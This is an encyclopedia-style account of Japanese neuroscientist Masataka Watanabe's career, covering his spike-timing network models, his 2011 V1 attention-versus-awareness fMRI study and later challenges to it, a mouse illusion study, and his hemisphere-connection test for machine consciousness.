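# Masataka Watanabe: the career of a University of Tokyo neuroscientist of consciousness

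## Who is Masataka Watanabe, and how did he train?

Masataka Watanabe (渡辺正峰 or 渡邉正峰, born 1970) is a Japanese neuroscientist who studies consciousness and an associate professor in the School of Engineering at the University of Tokyo. He is best known for a brain-imaging experiment, published in *Science* in 2011, on whether the first visual area of the human cortex plays any part in conscious seeing. He is also known for proposing that a person could find out whether a machine is conscious by connecting it to their own brain. He has since extended this proposal, which remains theoretical, into a scheme for moving a living person's mind into a computer.

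Masataka Watanabe is easy to confuse with Takamitsu Watanabe, who works at the same university's International Research Center for Neurointelligence (IRCN). Both study visual perception and have published with a co-author named R. Kanai. Masataka Watanabe trained as an engineer and had his doctorate by 1998. Takamitsu Watanabe trained as a physician and, according to IRCN's *Takamitsu Watanabe*, took a medical degree in 2007 and finished a doctorate in 2013.

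### Four terms

Watanabe uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience. In *Rethinking our consciousness*, a 2022 profile and interview in Research Features, he declines to give a general definition of the word and focuses on the part he finds most mysterious, the first-person experience of seeing, hearing or thinking that accompanies brain activity. A camera and a person can both register a red light, and the question is why the person also has an experience of seeing it.

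An electrode in the brain can record neurons firing, and anyone can check the reading, but it is not known which aspect of the firing gives rise to experience. Philosophers also ask how firing could give rise to experience at all, a puzzle they call the explanatory gap or the hard problem. Watanabe uses the two terms interchangeably and notes that some philosophers expect the problem never to be solved.

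V1, the primary visual cortex, is the first part of the cerebral cortex to receive signals from the eyes, which makes it a good place to test how far down the visual system the mechanisms of conscious vision extend. If V1 activity changes when a person becomes aware of an object, those mechanisms may include V1; otherwise, they presumably lie in higher areas.

Watanabe wrote his first papers about spiking neural networks, and he now proposes to build a conscious machine from one. In these models, units send each other brief pulses at particular moments, as biological neurons do, whereas the units in most artificial neural networks pass along numbers with no exact timing.

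### Degrees and posts

The fullest account of Watanabe's early career is the short biography in *At the edge of awareness* (2012), an article from the Japanese national research institute RIKEN. He was born in Funabashi, in Chiba prefecture. He graduated from the University of Tokyo's School of Engineering in 1993 and received his doctorate from the university in 1998. He then stayed for a postdoctoral year with Kazuyuki Aihara, with whom he had published as a student. In 1999 the university made him a research assistant (*joshu*, a junior faculty rank that some English profiles translate as "assistant professor").

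Sources differ on whether his next promotion, to associate professor, came in 2001 or 2002, but 2001 has much better support. RIKEN's 2012 article gives 2002. RIKEN's later Japanese profile, *渡邉 正峰*, gives 2001, as do Research Features and the publisher's note to his English-language book, *From Biological to Artificial Consciousness*. The national grant database, in the entry KAKEN's *Watanabe Masataka*, lists him as a research assistant in fiscal 2000 and an associate professor in fiscal 2001. Japan's fiscal year runs to the end of March, so a promotion in early 2002 would technically fit both the database and the 2012 article.

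After the promotion, he took a sabbatical year at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in the laboratory of Shinsuke Shimojo, who studies perception. The profiles give no dates for the sabbatical, but a joint abstract with Shimojo that KAKEN dates to 2006 suggests that it was in the first half of the 2000s.

His time in Germany is less clear. The publisher's note credits him with "a decade" at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he worked with Nikos Logothetis's department. RIKEN's 2012 biography lists him as a visiting scholar at the institute and, at the same time, a visiting researcher at RIKEN. The later RIKEN profile lists Caltech and Max Planck among the posts he held alongside the one in Tokyo. These accounts are compatible, since a visiting post can last ten years, but they do not support the idea that he left Tokyo for a decade and then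 returned. The gap in his KAKEN record between 2009 and 2023 does not settle the question, because the database records his affiliation only for years in which he took part in a funded project.

The Max Planck Society's publication catalogue lists Watanabe's 1997 paper, *Chaos in Neural Networks Composed of Coincidence Detector Neurons*, under Logothetis's department, although Watanabe was a doctoral student in Tokyo that year. A cataloguer most likely attached his later affiliation to the earlier paper.

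### What carries the message, the number of spikes or their timing?

Neurons communicate in spikes, brief electrical pulses that are all more or less alike, so the information has to lie in how many spikes there are or when they occur. Rate coding uses the average number of spikes over a period, while temporal coding uses the timing of each spike. Watanabe and Aihara (1998), in *A Simple Neural Network Model for Temporal Pulse Coding*, summarized the evidence at the time. Rate coding was the established view because the firing rates of single neurons in monkeys quantitatively matched the animals' judgements about what they saw. But William Softky and Christof Koch had found in 1993 that cortical neurons fire very irregularly, and had concluded that they respond to inputs arriving together rather than to a running total.

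Watanabe and Aihara thought the truth lay somewhere between rate coding and temporal coding. They still studied the temporal extreme because it had few models simple enough to analyse mathematically, whereas theorists of rate coding had the Hopfield model.

Their network consists of coincidence detectors, neurons that fire only when inputs arrive close together. Every connection has the same strength, which removes the usual way of storing information in a network. Only the delays differ, with each pulse taking its own fixed time to travel from one neuron to another. In the simplest version two neurons fire at each step. Call them A and B. Every other neuron then receives one pulse from each, and for neuron *i* the gap between the two arrivals is

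gap = |Δt + d(A,i) − d(B,i)|

where Δt is the time by which A fired later than B, and the two *d* terms are the travel times. The two neurons with the smallest gaps fire next, and the process repeats.

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration, but the travel times fall within the 8 to 12 time units that Watanabe and Aihara used in one of their simulations.

| Receiving neuron | Travel time from A | Travel time from B | Gap if A and B fire together | Gap if A fires 3 units after B |
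|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Q | 10.0 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| R | 8.5 | 11.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| S | 8.4 | 11.2 | 2.8 | 0.2 |

When A and B fire together, P and Q fire next. When A fires three units late, R and S do. The wiring is the same in both cases and so are the two senders, yet the signal goes somewhere else. This is what Watanabe meant by functional connectivity: which neurons effectively drive which others depends on spike timing, and can change from moment to moment. (Brain-imaging researchers use the phrase for something different, a correlation between the activity of two regions.)

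*A dynamic neural network with temporal coding and functional connectivity*, an earlier paper by Watanabe, Aihara and Kondo (1998), applied the idea to a spiking network with two kinds of input, a pattern to classify and a separate "program input". Changing the program input changed how the network classified patterns, without any rewiring. This is a simple model of context, in which the same stimulus can call for a different response depending on what else is going on.

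Watanabe and Aihara also used the simpler model to study how such a network behaves over time. Each neuron fires at the average of its two inputs' arrival times plus a lag, *a* × gap^γ, where the gap is the time between the inputs, so badly matched inputs produce a later spike. A small change in the timing of one pair of spikes alters the gaps at the next step, and *a* multiplies the effect. In simulations with 30 neurons, activity settled into a repeating cycle when *a* was small and was chaotic at *a* = 5. The journal version, *A network of coincidence detector neurons with periodic and chaotic dynamics* (Watanabe and Aihara, 2004), states the general rule that a network is more stable when its neurons' firing times depend less on small shifts in their inputs.

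For some settings the network had several stable cycles, and its starting state determined which one it settled into. Watanabe and Aihara suggested that the cycles might count as memories, as the stable states of a Hopfield network do, and they added a learning rule that made a chosen cycle more stable. The network was very simplified, with two neurons firing at a time and all connections equally strong. They left the combination of timing with varied connection strengths to later work.

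### Joining features into objects

In 2001 Watanabe applied functional connectivity to the binding problem. The visual system processes features such as colour and shape separately, at least in part, yet someone looking at a red square beside a green circle sees which colour goes with which shape. It is not obvious how this happens if "red", "green", "square" and "circle" are simply four groups of active neurons.

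Watanabe, Nakanishi and Aihara (2001), in *Solving the binding problem of the brain with bi-directional functional connectivity*, built a model with one primary map and two higher modules, each of which extracts a different feature from the map. The map holds fine detail about each location, while the modules hold coarser information drawn from the whole scene. Connections run in both directions between the map and the modules. An object corresponds to a group of neurons across the map and both modules, linked by the timing of their spikes for as long as the object is represented. The neurons in the group can change during that time. In simulations, several such groups existed at once even when they shared some neurons, as representing the red square and green circle requires.

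The abstract's more modest phrase, "one solution", is more accurate than "solving" in the title, because a simulation can show that a mechanism would work but not that brains use it. Testing that requires recordings from real neurons, and the 2001 paper offered a method of analysis for tracking such shifting groups.

By then Watanabe was also moving away from choosing between the two codes. In his report for fiscal 2000 on a grant for modelling higher brain functions, KAKEN's *機能的結合による大脳高次機能のモデリング* (2002), he pointed out a flaw in most such modelling. The theorist picks how quickly a model neuron's inputs fade, and that choice decides which code the neuron will use. If they fade quickly, the neuron can respond only to inputs that arrive together, and if they fade slowly, it adds up whatever arrives. To get round this, he devised a simplified neuron that fired much like the standard detailed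 model (the Hodgkin–Huxley equations) but needed several hundred times less computation, and connected thousands of them. In these networks the effective speed of fading changed with context, and both codes could exist in the same network. He conjectured from other researchers' recent experiments that brains use rate coding for outside events and temporal coding for internal processes such as prediction and expectation.

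### From models to experiments

His first detailed comparison with real neurons in the grant records came the following year, in KAKEN's *文脈依存型ニューラルネットワークの解析と生理実験データを用いた妥当性の検証*, a report on checking context-dependent networks against physiological data. Watanabe proposed training a many-layered network from reward one layer at a time, starting at the input, because training every layer at once tended not to converge. He then gave the model an attention task that Masamichi Sakagami's group at Tamagawa University had given to monkeys. In the trained model, neurons in the middle layers became active and quickly fell silent, while those in the last layer stayed active. Sakagami's recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex showed a similar division. The similarity is encouraging for the model but fairly weak support for the learning rule, because other rules might well produce the same two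 kinds of neuron.

According to RIKEN's biography, the year at Caltech was the turning point for Watanabe, who had been a theorist until then. Afterward, through work with several Japanese laboratories and with Logothetis, he added three methods: psychophysics, which measures how people's perceptions change as an experimenter varies a stimulus; the analysis of recordings from single neurons; and functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygenation as an indirect measure of neural activity.

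The publications in KAKEN show the change. With Shimojo he studied whether the motion aftereffect, the illusory drift people see after staring at something moving, follows the real motion or the motion they believed they saw. With Kanai he reported that the sudden appearance of an object makes time seem to stretch. In a 2008 paper closer to his later concerns, he and Maruya found that motion people could not consciously see still produced aftereffects, but only the kind associated with early stages of visual processing.

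Watanabe began using functional MRI in a project on reasoning. His 2005 grant summary in KAKEN uses the example of professional players of Japanese board games, who are said to find a few promising moves by intuition and then work through them on a mental board. He split this process into an unconscious search, a conscious series of mental steps and an evaluation of the result, and set out to find the brain regions behind each. In his next project, listed in KAKEN as *脳高次機能のモデル化による推論機構の解析* (2006–2007), he studied how the brain infers what is in the world from incomplete sensory information. The project's keywords include "generative model", the idea that higher brain areas run a simulation of the world and correct it against sensory input. Years later, this became his leading candidate for the basis of consciousness.

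It also shaped how he first interpreted signals from V1. At the 2007 Society for Neuroscience meeting in San Diego, he presented scans in which V1 responded more strongly to a stimulus people could not see than to one they could. He took the extra activity for prediction error, the mismatch between the brain's simulation and its input. He thought then that awareness made a difference in V1, but his 2011 experiment with Logothetis contradicted that view.

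## What did he find in his work with Nikos Logothetis?

When Watanabe began working with Logothetis, neuroscientists disagreed about whether V1 takes part in conscious seeing or only passes signals on to areas that do. People need V1 for normal sight, but that does not settle the question, because they also need the optic nerve, and nobody thinks awareness arises there. Researchers therefore looked for brain activity that changes with a person's experience while the image reaching the eyes stays the same.

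In binocular rivalry, an experimenter shows a different picture to each eye, and the viewer usually sees one picture for a few seconds, then the other, then the first again. The input to the eyes stays constant while the experience switches.

Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to report which picture they were seeing and recorded from single neurons as they did so. Few neurons in V1 changed their activity in line with the reports. *Neural processing of visual information under interocular suppression*, a critical review by Sterzer, Stein and colleagues (2014), put the share at about 20% for V1 and the neighbouring area V2 together. Watanabe told RIKEN that it was 10 to 15% for V1 alone, and that awareness "barely" modulated even those neurons. In higher visual areas, many more neurons became active when the monkey saw the picture those neurons responded to most strongly.

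Brain scans of people seemed to contradict this. In 2000, Polonsky, Blake and colleagues reported in *Neuronal activity in human primary visual cortex correlates with perception* that functional MRI responses in V1 rose and fell strongly as people's perception alternated. According to Sterzer and colleagues, some later studies found changes as large as those produced by physically swapping the pictures, while another found changes only 28% as large.

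One possible explanation is that scanners and electrodes measure different things. The BOLD signal depends on blood oxygenation, which can change even when neurons do not fire more often. In *Divergence of fMRI and neural signals in V1 during perceptual suppression*, Maier and colleagues (2008) took both measurements in the same two monkeys. The signals agreed well during ordinary viewing but diverged when a stimulus disappeared from the animals' perception.

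Watanabe pursued another explanation, attention. People tend to attend to what they see, and attention increases V1 activity whether or not awareness does. There was already a hint that attention mattered, from a study of flash suppression. In this effect, a picture shown to one eye is normally hidden when a different picture appears to the other eye half a second later. Moradi and Heeger (2009), in *Inter-ocular contrast normalization in human visual cortex*, found that showing one picture first made no difference to V1 responses when people were attending to something else.

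### The 2011 experiment

To separate awareness from attention, Watanabe needed to control what people saw without asking them about it, because asking would draw their attention to the target. Rivalry was unsuitable because it switches unpredictably, so the experimenter depends on the viewer's reports to know when. He used continuous flash suppression instead. Tsuchiya and Koch (2005), in *Continuous flash suppression reduces negative afterimages*, had shown that flashing a new image into one eye about ten times a second reliably hides a picture in the other eye, for at least ten times as long as rivalry does.

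Watanabe, Cheng and colleagues (2011), in *Attention but not awareness modulates the BOLD signal in the human V1*, scanned seven people. The team included Yusuke Murayama from Logothetis's department in Tübingen, and Kang Cheng and Keiji Tanaka from RIKEN. The target was a faint, drifting pattern of stripes inside a flickering ring. People could see both when the target and the ring went to the same eye, but the ring made the target invisible when they went to different eyes, even though the display contained the same elements.

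In half the trials participants attended to the target and reported whether they could see it. In the other half they watched for a particular letter in a rapid series outside the target area. This gave four conditions:

| Task | Target visible (same eye as ring) | Target invisible (other eye) |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the target | Strong V1 response | About equally strong |
| Attend to the letters | Roughly half as strong | Roughly half as strong |

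The flickering ring was a much stronger stimulus than the target and could easily have swamped its signal. But V1 is laid out as a map of the visual field, so the ring and the target activated different patches. The researchers located the target's patch and measured the response there.

Attention almost doubled the BOLD signal while visibility had almost no effect, according to the Max Planck Society's *Attention and awareness uncoupled* (2011). The comparison in the top row of the table is more informative because participants attended to the target in both cases but reported seeing it in only one. The bottom row is harder to interpret because some researchers doubt that people can be aware of something without attending to it.

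Watanabe told RIKEN that he was surprised to find "zero modulation of awareness in V1" and would not have believed the result three years earlier. He now thought that attention had probably "contaminated" earlier human studies. He did not say whether these included his own 2007 scans, in which V1 had responded more to the invisible stimulus. Attention might explain that result too, since a person searching for a hidden target could attend to it more closely than to a visible one, but this is only a guess.

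Scientists disagree about whether mechanisms of consciousness are spread throughout the visual system or belong to a privileged set of areas, neurons or patterns of activity. Watanabe calls the second view the modern homunculus model, after the "little human" that an older theory placed inside the head. He thought his data might favour this view but did not consider what he called the "Battle of V1" settled. He told the Max Planck Society that the experiment was "one of a kind" and that others should follow it up with different stimuli, measurement methods and species.

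Christof Koch concluded more firmly, in his 2012 Scientific American column *Consciousness Does Not Reside Here*, that consciousness is restricted to higher regions. He and Francis Crick had proposed in 1995 that V1 neurons do not directly contribute to visual consciousness, because in macaques they have no direct connections to the frontal lobe. Koch was "very pleased" with the new result, which he took as evidence for their proposal. The experiment could not establish his conclusion, since it measured the effect of visibility in V1 and did not show where such effects begin.

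### The challenge to the null result

Watanabe and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of visibility. There may have been no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Researchers can partly distinguish these possibilities by calculating how large an effect the experiment would probably have missed, or by using Bayesian statistics to weigh "no effect" against "some effect".

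The first of three weaknesses that Sterzer and colleagues pointed out in the experiment was the small amount of data. Each participant completed six to nine runs, with a single 16-second trial per condition in each run, or about two minutes of scanning per condition. Seven people is also a small group, although the attention effect was large enough to appear in all of them.

The second weakness was that the "invisible" target may have been faintly visible. Participants only had to tell visible targets from invisible ones, so they could have called a clear target visible and a dim one invisible. Trials with no target would have provided a check.

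Finally, each block of invisible trials included two brief presentations of a visible target, and each block of visible trials included two of an invisible target. These "catch trials" would have made the two kinds of block more alike. The second and third problems would both tend to make any real difference between visible and invisible targets look smaller.

A stronger challenge came from a new experiment by Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger (2013), reported in *Continuous flash suppression modulates cortical activity in early visual cortex*. They used a very similar display, collected many more trials and kept participants busy with another task. They found that V1 responded less when the target and the mask were shown to different eyes. When the target was faint enough to become invisible, V1 responded no more strongly than it did to the mask alone.

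They found that V1 activity also fell for higher-contrast targets, which people could still see with the mask in the other eye, so a drop in V1 activity did not always mean a loss of awareness. Yuval-Greenberg and Heeger concluded that flash suppression weakens the target's signal, much as lowering its contrast would. On this account, V1 helps determine whether a target becomes visible, because a weak signal may not be enough for the later areas that V1 feeds. That would be true even if awareness arose entirely in those later areas.

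The 2013 study contradicts Watanabe's "zero modulation" but does not show that V1 activity is part of conscious experience. His comparison between attention and visibility is still fairly well supported. Sterzer and colleagues found the 2013 evidence convincing, but noted that the effect was subtle compared with the attention effect reported in 2011 and the effects of suppression in higher visual areas. They also accepted that attention might explain much of the large V1 effect in earlier human studies.

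Later work on monkeys supports the idea that suppression in V1 and loss of awareness are separate. In *Binocular Flash Suppression in the Primary Visual Cortex*, a study from Logothetis's department, Bahmani, Murayama and colleagues (2014) recorded from awake and anaesthetized macaques and found a small but significant effect of flash suppression in V1 in both states. If the anaesthetized animals were not aware of anything, the effect cannot have depended on awareness.

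The most recent evidence shows much stronger suppression. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding*, imaged about 3,000 V1 neurons that were sensitive to the orientation of stripes in two awake macaques. When one eye saw the stripes, showing a flickering mask to the other eye reduced the neurons' orientation responses by 84% in one monkey and 61% in the other. Neurons that favoured the eye seeing the mask lost their orientation tuning completely. Even so, a computer program could use the remaining activity to identify which of 12 orientations the monkey had been shown, with an accuracy of 82% in one animal and 90% in the other, compared with about 8% for guessing.

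These numbers can't be compared directly with those from the human experiments. Chen and colleagues compared a target with a mask to the same target without one. The human studies used the mask in both conditions and changed which eye saw it, so any suppression that the mask caused in both arrangements would have cancelled out. The study is good evidence that flash suppression weakens signals in V1, and it makes it more likely that the 2011 null result came from the design and the small amount of data. But the macaques viewed the images passively and nobody tested what they were aware of, so the study leaves open whether V1 contributes to awareness itself.

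### A side project on the BOLD signal

In 2013 Watanabe, Logothetis and three colleagues published a paper in *Current Biology* about the BOLD signal. When neurons become active, blood oxygenation nearby rises over several seconds, and most functional MRI studies measure this rise. Some researchers had reported a small drop just before the rise, called the initial dip, but others had trouble finding one.

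Watanabe's team showed that the timing of the rise varies by seconds between trials, so averaging all the trials can hide the dip under early rises. When they averaged only trials with a late peak, the dip appeared in most of the places they measured in the visual cortex, and it located the activity more precisely than the later rise did.

### An illusion in the mouse brain

Watanabe had asked for tests in other species and with other methods. His later work with Logothetis's department used electrodes in mice. Saeedi, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied how V1 responds to something not physically in the image, in *Brightness illusions drive a neuronal response in the primary visual cortex*. Watanabe was the last-named author, and Logothetis was a co-author.

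They used a black-and-white version of an illusion called neon colour spreading. The mice saw sets of thin white circles on a black background, with some segments coloured grey. To a human viewer, the grey seems to spread into the empty space and form bars that look darker than the black around them. The researchers made these illusory bars drift across the screen by changing which segments were grey.

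There were two comparison stimuli. One was a real drifting grating made of grey bars. The other had the same changing grey segments as the illusion, but extra white circles on either side of each segment stopped the grey from appearing to spread. A neuron reacting only to the grey segments should have responded to this version too.

The team recorded from 19 awake mice with their heads held still. In the first six, they analysed 520 V1 neurons that responded to the stimuli. About 57% responded to both the real and the illusory gratings, 40% only to the real one and 3% only to the illusory one. Responses to the illusion were weaker, but most neurons preferred the same direction of movement in both cases. The version with blocked spreading produced no response.

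The timing of the responses also suggested that the neurons followed apparent brightness. The dark illusory bars appeared where the real grating had its light bars, so such neurons should have fired half a cycle out of step with their response to the real grating. In the 209 neurons suitable for this analysis, the average shift was 178 degrees, almost exactly half a cycle.

Each V1 neuron responds to a small patch of the visual field, and in the first experiment some of these patches contained parts of the circles. The researchers therefore spaced the circles further apart for the other 13 mice and picked out 234 neurons whose patches were almost entirely empty. Of these, 104 still responded to the illusion.

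V1 took longer to respond to the illusion than to the real grating, about 99 milliseconds on average compared with 66. The delay remained when the researchers compared responses of equal strength. One would expect this delay if the signal first had to travel to higher visual areas and back.

To test that explanation, they interfered with two higher areas, LM and LI, in six mice. They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light, to switch on inhibitory neurons, which suppressed others around them. V1's average response to the illusion fell, while its response to the real grating did not change significantly.

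This is the study's only direct test of feedback, and its evidence is fairly weak, much weaker than the evidence that V1 responds to the illusion. The *p*-value was 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis covered 85 V1 neurons, of which only about 37 responded to the illusion. Saeedi and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not target the neurons in LM and LI that covered the same part of the visual field as the V1 neurons, and that some of the illusory signal might already be present in the input from the thalamus, the relay between the eyes and the cortex.

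### Does a response to an illusion mean awareness?

Watanabe reported in 2011 that awareness made no difference in V1, and in 2024 he helped to show that V1 responds to an illusion, but the two experiments tested different things. In the first, people looked at a real target that was sometimes visible and sometimes not. In the second, mice looked at an image that suggested bars where there were none, and the researchers did not compare the times the mice saw the illusion with the times they missed it.

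Higher areas might infer from the grey segments that there are probably dark bars in the gaps, and send this inference back to V1. V1 neurons would then respond as if the bars were there. The animal's experience of the bars, if it had one, could still depend entirely on the higher areas. Such feedback is also central to the generative models Watanabe had studied in Tokyo.

The researchers measured the mice's pupils for signs that they perceived the illusion. Human pupils widen when something merely looks darker and narrow when it looks brighter. In six mice, the pupils widened by about 6% for the illusion and narrowed by about 8% for the real grating. They stayed the same for the version with blocked spreading, although the screen dimmed by the same tiny amount as in the illusion.

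This suggests that the illusion affected more than V1, but a pupil can respond by reflex, without awareness. Saeedi and colleagues called their claim about perception "limited" and wrote that their findings showed V1 "sensing" the illusion, which might be distinct from perceiving it. They suggested training mice to report which of two stimuli looked brighter. Testing awareness would require a further step, such as hiding the illusion on some trials and checking whether the response in V1 persisted.

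Watanabe has also written up a mouse study on visual masking, with Logothetis among the co-authors, that addresses V1's role more directly. His laboratory's website lists the manuscript as "in revision", with no date or journal. According to the title, mouse V1 is not part of the "reverberant neural circuitry critical for visual perception", meaning the loops of activity between brain areas on which seeing depends. This would be an important result because many theorists believe that conscious perception requires feedback to V1. It would also be compatible with the illusion study, since V1 could receive feedback that perception does not need. Other researchers cannot check the evidence until the paper appears.

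## Why did he turn to artificial consciousness, and how would he test for it?

Watanabe wrote a textbook chapter on consciousness in 2010, and the Max Planck Society's 2011 announcement of the V1 experiment mentioned the explanatory gap. But the earliest firm date for his interest in conscious machines is April 2014, when he gave a talk in Tucson, Arizona, called "A Turing test for visual qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red). OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the notice for a later lecture at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, lists the talk as a reference. A few days after Tucson, he presented the idea at Berkeley.

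He then made the case in a 2017 book, *脳の意識 機械の意識* ("Brain Consciousness, Machine Consciousness"). An extended English edition, translated by Tony Gonzalez, followed in 2022. He addressed philosophers directly in *Creating Conscious Machines* (2024), a paper in *Kagaku tetsugaku*, the journal of Japan's Philosophy of Science Society. His laboratory's website lists another book on consciousness from 2024 and two from 2025, one of them written with Yukihiro Nobuhara.

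Watanabe told Research Features that his main motive was to "scientifically demystify" consciousness. He needed a test for machine consciousness to do that, and his uploading procedure began as that test. He also has a personal motive. In an interview with the writer Shinsuke Tada (2022) for the official website of the manga series *Dragon Ball*, he said he intended to try the procedure on himself eventually, after animal experiments, and would like to travel into deep space as a small box if it worked.

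The V1 work may have pushed him towards machines by showing him how little experiments on a living brain can settle. This is an inference, but his general argument makes it reasonable.

### A law for consciousness

Watanabe's argument starts from the observation that science does not explain everything. He told Research Features that tracing any theory back far enough leads to natural laws, such as the constancy of the speed of light. Einstein assumed this constancy rather than deriving it from anything deeper, worked out what would follow, and left others to check. Watanabe cites Arthur Eddington, whose observations supported relativity. The example is a little loose, because Eddington measured the bending of starlight by the Sun, a prediction of Einstein's later theory of gravity, but it still shows that an assumption nobody can prove directly can be tested.

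A science of consciousness would then need its own law, which Watanabe describes as an experimentally verifiable rule linking "some aspect of neural dynamics to subjective experience". The rule would specify which physical processes come with experience.

Watanabe thinks that living brains, though we know they are conscious, allow too little experimental variation to test a proposed law of consciousness. Suppose that experience depends on the exact timing of spikes under one law, and on feedback from higher brain areas to lower ones under another. Blocking the feedback in a living brain will also disturb the timing, so the result may not favour either law. In the mouse illusion study, it was similarly difficult to isolate the feedback to V1. In a simulated network, a researcher could change one feature and hold the other fixed.

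He therefore concludes that researchers should build candidate conscious machines and see which ones work, an approach he calls "analysis by synthesis". The approach is useless unless they can tell whether a machine is conscious. He compares working without such a test to developing an aircraft on the airless Moon, where nobody could find out whether a prototype flew.

### From chaos to the generative model

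His first candidate for the law was quite different from the present one. In the abstract of the Berkeley talk, *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis* (Watanabe, 2014), he divided neural activity into its average over time and the fluctuation around that average. He took the average to be the content of consciousness, such as the shape or colour a person sees, and the fluctuation to be consciousness itself. Because the system is chaotic, even a tiny local change in the content would set off a wave of fluctuation through the whole system, and he thought this could explain why experience seems to be a single whole. The idea recalls the chaotic networks he had studied with Aihara in the 1990s.

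By 2022 he had a new candidate. Watanabe's English book proposes that consciousness emerges from a neural algorithm, meaning a procedure that the brain carries out, and the procedure he favours is the generative model. Take someone who sees a dark shape on a chair in a dim room. Higher areas of the brain settle on a guess, say a cat, and generate the pattern of activity that a cat on the chair ought to produce in lower areas. The brain compares this pattern with what is actually arriving from the eyes. If there is a mismatch where the ears should be, the higher areas revise the guess, perhaps to a folded jumper, and generate a new pattern. This continues until the simulation fits the input reasonably well. Watanabe's candidate law is that experience accompanies this process. (The makers of AI programs that produce text and images also call them generative models. Those programs need not contain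 a loop of this kind between a simulated world and the senses.)

A law of this sort doesn't require living cells, so if it is true, a machine that carried out the right procedure would be conscious. But there is little evidence for the law. Neuroscientists have some reason to think that the brain predicts its input, and Watanabe's mouse study is consistent with that, but a brain could run a generative model without the model being what makes it conscious. His faculty page cautiously calls the choice of architecture a "working hypothesis" and gives the generative model only as an example.

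Ryota Kanai, Watanabe's co-author on the study of stretched time, also assumed in *反実仮想的な情報生成による人工意識の構築* (2017) that consciousness follows a natural law and that a machine could satisfy it. To work out what consciousness is for, he looked at tasks that seem to require it, such as short-term memory and planning actions. He concluded that they all involve the ability to generate sensory representations of situations that are not present, using an internal model. Kanai's approach suggests looking for consciousness through what a system can do, but Watanabe does not think any such evidence could be enough.

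### Why not just watch what the machine does?

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that looks and behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. If such a being is possible, we could not detect the difference by talking to it or watching it. Watanabe gave Tada the example of *Dragon Ball* androids that show fear in battle. Someone may have programmed them to display fear, or they may have learned to imitate it.

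Experiments in his own field give Watanabe more concrete evidence that what a brain processes differs from what it experiences. In Logothetis's binocular rivalry experiments, the monkeys' visual cortex processed both pictures, although the animals reported seeing only one at a time. If a living brain can process a picture without experiencing it, a machine that recognizes pictures may not experience them either.

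Watanabe also does not think that looking inside the machine would show whether it is conscious. An engineer could inspect every unit in the network but would not know which features to look for without an established law of consciousness. The tests are meant to establish that law. On his faculty page, he proposes two objective checks to decide which machines are worth testing. The machine should be able to recognize things visually, and its activity should resemble the noisy activity of mammalian brains.

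Other people behave as if they are conscious, and they also have brains like our own and evolved in the same way. A machine that engineers have trained to act like a person lacks this second kind of evidence, so one can doubt that it is conscious without also demanding that people wire their brains together to prove that they are. Watanabe needs only the weaker claim that a machine's humanlike behaviour leaves open whether it is conscious, not the claim that zombies are likely.

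### The hemisphere test

That leaves only the experimenter's own experience as a test. Watanabe proposes connecting a machine to a human brain so that the person can "see" whether the machine is conscious. His method of connecting them comes from studies of split-brain patients.

Each hemisphere of the brain receives what a person sees on the opposite side of the point they are looking at. The hemispheres exchange signals mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of fibres that surgeons have cut in some people with severe epilepsy. Roger Sperry, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on such patients, concluded that the cut leaves each hemisphere with its own stream of consciousness.

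The halves may still appear from the outside to work as one. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (2017) recounts a task in which patients had to say aloud a number that only the right hemisphere had seen, although speech depends on the left. They eventually managed it because the right hemisphere nodded the head the correct number of times, and the left counted the nods and spoke, apparently unaware of the trick. This illustrates why Watanabe distrusts behaviour.

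He takes from Sperry the premise that both hemispheres produce visual experience, each for its own half of the visual field. He calls this arrangement "master-master." In an intact brain, the two experiences somehow join into a single scene. The alternative is that one hemisphere produces all the experience and the other only sends it processed signals.

In the test, a machine replaces one hemisphere and connects to the remaining one as the missing half did. Suppose it replaces the right hemisphere, leaving the subject with the left, which usually controls speech. The subject looks at a dot on a wall, and someone puts a blue cup to the left of the dot. The biological hemisphere gets no signal about the cup from the eyes, since the cup is in the machine's half of the visual field. The machine receives and processes an image of the cup, for example from a camera.

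If the subject saw nothing to the left of the dot, this would not prove that the machine was unconscious. The machine might have a separate stream of consciousness that had failed to join the subject's, as in Sperry's account of the split brain.

The subject might instead know that there is a cup on the left, and even be able to say that it is blue, without seeing it. The connection would then deliver information but no visual experience.

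In the case that interests Watanabe, the subject sees the cup in its proper place, as vividly as anything on the right, in one continuous scene. He argues that if neither hemisphere normally produces the other's visual experience, the biological hemisphere cannot be producing the experience of the cup. The subject must therefore conclude that visual consciousness has arisen in the machine and joined with their own.

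Only the subject would have this evidence directly. Everyone else would have to rely on the subject's report of seeing a cup, which is again behavioural evidence. Sceptics could repeat the test on themselves, but they would have to lose a hemisphere's connections to do so.

### Could the biological half be doing all the work?

The weakest step in the argument is from "I see the cup" to "the machine is conscious". People with visual implants can see flashes of light when the device stimulates their brain, and nobody takes this as evidence that the implant is conscious. The brain produces the experience from the implant's signals. The remaining hemisphere might do the same with the machine's signals.

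Watanabe answered this in 2014, arguing that if the machine's connections copied those between real hemispheres, "authentic and fine-grained" experience could arise only if the machine had its own stream of consciousness. His argument depended on an assumption about those connections and about stimulus invariance, the tendency of some neurons to respond to a thing in the same way despite changes in how it appears. A neuron that responds to cups of any size, in any position, does not pass on their size or position. His reasoning seems to be that the signals crossing between the hemispheres are too coarse to build a detailed picture from, so the detail must be experienced where the machine processes it. V1 does carry fine detail, but Watanabe cited his 2011 finding that awareness made no difference there. Later challenges to that finding therefore matter for this argument too.

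He concluded that it should be possible to find two objects that the subject could tell apart by sight even though the signals crossing the interface were the same for both. For example, two patterns of fine stripes, both in the machine's half of the visual field, might differ slightly. The subject would see the difference and say which was which, even though the biological hemisphere, which controls speech, had received identical signals in the two cases. Watanabe acknowledged that this would be "clearly violating the law of physics", but thought that something like it probably happens in intact brains.

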